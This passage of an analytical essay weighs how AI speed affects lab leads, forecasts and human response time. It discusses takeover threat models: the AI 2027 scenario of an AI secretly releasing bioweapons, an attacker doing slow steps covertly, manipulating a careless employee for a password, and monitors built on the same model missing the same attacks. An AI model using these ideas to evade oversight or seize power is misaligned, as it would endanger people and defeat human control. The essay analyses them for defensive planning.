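| None | 200 months | 20,000 months |
| 1% | 101 months | 198 months |
| 10% | 18 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 4 months |

Arbital expects fast serial thought to amplify a two-month lead "by many orders of magnitude". But if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the lead can grow at most tenfold. That could still extend the lead by eighteen months, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Nobody knows what share of the most important work can't be sped up.

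A project that trails the leader will also speed up when it reaches the same point. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, at first gave this too little weight. Kokotajlo argued from the Industrial Revolution, when a 30-year technological lead would have given a country a great advantage. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough to dominate the world. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain that ability at 30% or more.

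Kokotajlo later described a mistake in this reasoning in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). A company with 30 secret ideas is 30 months ahead of a rival that has one idea a month. If everyone begins to have ten ideas a month, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of only three months. Kokotajlo gives the example of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

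A leader can keep its lead, measured in time, only if most of its progress comes from its own secret discoveries. If nine-tenths comes from published work, followers speed up almost as much as the leader. Spies and leaks also help followers, but they work at human speed and may not keep up with faster research. Kokotajlo thought this made a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it outweighed the automatic shrinking of leads.

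### Speed and numbers in the Navier–Stokes proof

Roughly 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in 88 hours. Their work amounts to at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, because some agents were moved over from other problems during the run, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI moved them after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in around 50 hours, or about 2.5 working years.

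Most of the 440 years was parallel work. The agents' writing speed gives an estimate of how much serial thought could fit into 88 hours. They wrote 130 billion tokens, an average of 41 tokens a second for each agent, or about 1,850 words a minute. That is 36 times as fast as the average person types and 8 times as fast as the average person reads. At those ratios, one agent working for 88 hours without a break could do between four months and a little over a year and a half of a person's full-time work.

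By this estimate, each agent worked 8 to 36 times as fast as a person, and the number of agents multiplied the total work by up to 10,000. Typing and reading speeds are poor measures of thought, since a mathematician can reject a bad idea in a second without writing anything, while a model may write a thousand words to do the same. Still, the estimate suggests that this run was more like a very large and fairly fast research institute than a single mind running at thousands of times human speed.

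OpenAI organized the work to suit a large number of agents. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. It then used its coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful findings between groups. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so messages made up only a small share of what they wrote.

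Speed still mattered. Ten thousand mathematicians working 88 hours each would also have put in 440 working years, but each would have had just over two working weeks to follow an idea to its end.

The run also shows how quickly a follower can move. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumour concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. On OpenAI's account, it had a proof of the more famous problem four days later, on 5 September, so fast AI can help a follower overtake as well as help a leader pull away. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that a dispute over credit followed.

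### Experiments, construction and consent

An AI working on a mathematical proof needs nothing from the outside world except electricity. Most other projects need experiments, materials or other people's agreement, and Kevin Kelly objects that these would soon limit how fast an AI could proceed. Faster thinking would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for a year, or the time concrete takes to harden.

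The usual reply is that a fast mind would reorganize its work to wait less. It could run many experiments at once, replace some with simulations and think longer about which ones to run. *Superintelligence 5* mentions another possibility from Bostrom's book, that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. In the table above, cutting the share of work spent waiting from 10% to 1% makes a project with 100-fold speed more than five times faster overall. If the share stays at 10%, making the mind another 100 times faster speeds up the project by only 9%.

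How far a project could go in this direction depends on the field. AI research is a favourable case because its experiments run on computers, although large training runs still take weeks or months. Biology is less favourable because cells grow at their own pace and simulations of them often fail to predict what happens in a living body.

Distance would also slow a very fast mind. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which would seem like 17 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Copies of it on opposite sides of the world would have to work fairly independently.

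Getting other people's consent is harder to speed up by redesigning the work. People still need time to read a persuasive message, and a board or a parliament still has to meet. But an AI could talk to a million people at the same time, and some plans need only a few of them. Finding one careless employee with the right password would involve far less waiting than winning a majority in parliament.

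### The limits of computing power

Thinking also takes chips and electricity. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Willison estimates on his weblog that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, including those for other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. Running 10,000 agents for a year would cost about $650 million. These figures are rough because OpenAI used a more advanced model, whose real costs could be higher or lower. They suggest that a large developer could already pay for thousands of agents to work continuously on something it cares about, while a small agency or a university could not.

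Making each AI agent faster is harder than running more agents. Claude Opus 5's fast mode is 2.5 times as fast as its normal one, and a developer can't make a model write 100 times faster just by adding chips, because each token depends on the ones before it. Better hardware and smaller models with the same abilities could make each agent faster, but how much and how soon is uncertain.

A developer could also get more out of the chips it has. If its AI finds ways to do the same thinking with a tenth of the computing power, it can run ten times as many agents. A takeoff driven by such savings would avoid the slowest step, building data centres. But testing ideas for better methods also uses computing power. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence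 explosion"?*, is also sceptical. Both wrote before METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate makes it harder to argue that AI assistance has little effect on the pace of research, though a doubling is still far from a takeoff in weeks.

### Rivals with fast AI of their own

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that one project could outpace everyone else. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book and asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could come to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of thousands of separate skills, and that a system would have to be better at a great many of them to beat the world. Industry similarly needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who heard it was coming might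 have pictured one blacksmith creating it alone and taking command of the town.

In a 2023 essay, Hanson added that three things are each rare: very sudden advances, advances that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* replied that the first two may go together, since an AI able to improve itself could produce both. For example, if each happened in one case out of ten, all three would coincide in one case out of a thousand if they were independent, but in one out of a hundred if the first two always came together.

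Hanson also expects the transition to an economy dominated by AI to last roughly a decade, which he considers enough time to notice problems. The average US workplace safety standard takes seven years, so one could be completed in that time. He bases his estimate on a pattern in a handful of earlier changes in economic growth, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what justifies extending that pattern to AI.

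The researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another reader objected that a project would not have to outgrow the world economy if it could control or steal a small, well-chosen part of it.

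Lambert sees two or perhaps three companies consolidating as an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Neither Hanson's picture of innovation spread across the world nor Bostrom's of a single leader therefore fits 2026 very well. Each company would have a competitor of similar speed, but with so few of them, a merger, a theft or one long-kept secret could leave a single company in front.

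*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI systems that end up thinking 2,400 times faster than people, so that each day gives them more than six years of thought. In one of its two endings, the AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities and then triggers them, killing most people within hours. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers what defenders could do with fast AI.

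Buterin objects that the scenario greatly increases the attacker's powers while hardly changing everyone else's. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors. Buterin supposes that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases, infects up to 18 others when nobody is immune. These measures would reduce that to about one, the point at which outbreaks stop growing.

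An air filter works equally well against a fast attacker and a slow one because it doesn't have to react to anything, but someone has to install it first. Buterin says the defence also depends on the AI not already controlling local security forces everywhere, not being able to hack all defences at once, and not having persuaded people that they don't need any. A system with a large enough lead might break all of these conditions, and Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

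### Institutions that adopt AI slowly

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they can use a new invention well. If hospitals, banks and ministries adopt AI slowly, even a very fast and capable system will control little of what they do.

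In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on AI progress. Part of the disagreement is about who has to adopt the technology. A company that develops AI can use it for its own research without waiting for customers, and Anthropic's figures show that Anthropic does this. A hostile system could also break into a hospital's computers without the hospital having adopted it.

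Slow adoption also affects the people who would have to respond. A regulator that takes five years to approve its first AI tools will face much faster companies in the meantime. So the thesis that adoption will be slow gives more reason to expect gradual economic change than to expect public institutions to keep up with the few organizations that adopt AI early.

In September 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to Anthropic's report that AI leads a quarter of its research and development. He wrote that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, and that software companies where AI writes nearly all the code deliver improvements only moderately faster. Even if AI could do every task that someone can specify, people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. Narayanan considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control and wants regulators to focus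 on preventing a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people. His proposal implies that a company could remove the bottleneck, so the protection it offers depends on rules or restraint.

### Sabotage before a takeoff

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that if one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals could disrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Under their proposal, this threat would deter any country from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses the proposal.

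One proposal for dealing with AI's speed is to prepare the response in advance. A data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide, so rivals can plan an attack on it long before the software inside becomes dangerous. They then only need to recognize when to act.

Detection may be the weakest point in a plan to stop a rival's AI takeoff by sabotage. Rivals can easily see a data centre being built but not a better algorithm, so a takeoff driven by software could begin in a building that had looked harmless for years. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on weak evidence may start a war over an ordinary training run, much as the warning systems Schelling described could mistake a seagull for a bomber. In Powell's model, a declining state attacks over smaller expected shifts in power when it would lose less by attacking, so easy sabotage could make such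 conflicts more common. Sabotage also works only while the leader depends on a few buildings that its rivals can find.

### The forecasts of November 2026

How soon this matters depends on when AI can do research without people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

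METR's report on Anthropic influenced the group most. The group calculates from it that AI alone has made the company's progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive of the group's models.

The methods behind the forecast make different assumptions about speed.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Does further automation speed up progress? |
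|---|---|---|
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 | No |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Yes |
| The group's full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | Yes |

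The three methods in the table that ignore further automation still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so the forecast depends on the recent pace continuing rather than on a feedback loop. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which the sceptics about computing power dispute. The full model gives a later date when the group also requires AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

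Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Much of the forecast depends on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company. The group's views have also changed a lot in a short time. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed.

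In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%. In November, though, they estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

These dates don't show how much time others would have to respond. A superhuman AI researcher might not think 100 times faster than a person, since its advantage could come from better judgment or from large numbers of copies. The forecasts concern research and office work, so they are little guide to how fast such a system could build things, persuade people or fight.

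### Actions with few slow steps

How much time others have to respond depends on the action as well as the AI. The next table gives a rough comparison based on the kinds of work each action involves.

| Action | What it has to wait for | Who might notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers and copying files | Very little, once there is a way in | Automated monitors |
| Trading on a large scale | Exchange limits and settlement | Exchanges and banks |
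| Winning over officials or voters | People reading, talking and deciding | The people it approaches and their colleagues |
| Making a biological weapon | Supplies, laboratory work and the spread of infection | Suppliers, laboratories and disease surveillance |
| Building factories or an army | Materials, machines and construction | Almost anyone nearby |

In software and mathematics, AI can also check its own results without waiting for anyone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) estimates how long a task AI can complete with 50% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. For tasks whose results are easy to verify, the estimate is around 20 times as long as for METR's standard set of tasks. Finding a way into a computer system is quite easy to verify, since an attempt either works or fails within moments.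 The same is true of finding the flaw in order to repair it, but a defender also has to get the repair installed on every machine.

Slow steps give others time to respond only once others notice them. In *AI 2027*, the AI needs weeks or months to spread its weapons, but nobody detects them until the attack is almost over. An attacker can therefore do the slow work early and in secret, leaving only a quick last step. Monitoring air or waste water for unfamiliar viruses, as Buterin recommends, would help by giving people earlier warning. For actions near the top of the table, earlier detection gains minutes or hours at most, which is little use unless people have already decided what should happen.

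### Handing the response to AI

Defenders who are too slow can let AI respond for them, much as exchanges use automatic trading halts. In a 2007 talk that a reader transcribed beneath Grace's notes, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people probably couldn't monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but that other AIs could. Buterin similarly wants people, especially officials, to have loyal AI systems that can warn them when another AI is trying to manipulate them.

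Whether faster AI gives people more time to respond depends on which decisions they hand over to it. Suppose a monitoring program detects an intrusion and disconnects the affected computers within a second, and a person decides an hour later whether to reconnect them. The disconnection can be reversed, and it gives the person an hour to make the more important decision. If the program could also launch a counterattack, it could do so before the person had time to stop it, and nobody could undo the attack.

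People can also lose control less visibly, by approving recommendations they have no time to understand. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that people who have control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it. Narayanan answers that people don't need to take part in every task, as long as the process has enough points where they can oversee it. That seems right for routine work, but an attack that lasts 20 minutes may have no such point.

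Defensive AI may also share the attacker's weaknesses. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred will get past both. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Only two or three companies make the best models, so many defenders will be running models closely related to the one they are guarding against.

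An automatic pause that lasts until a person has decided avoids some of these problems, because the person decides after the danger has stopped growing. But the faster the AI, the more work is lost during the pause. An AI running at 100 times human speed would lose the equivalent of more than four days of human thinking in an hour. A developer in a close race would be tempted to shorten the pause or let another AI end it, especially if its rivals had no such rule.
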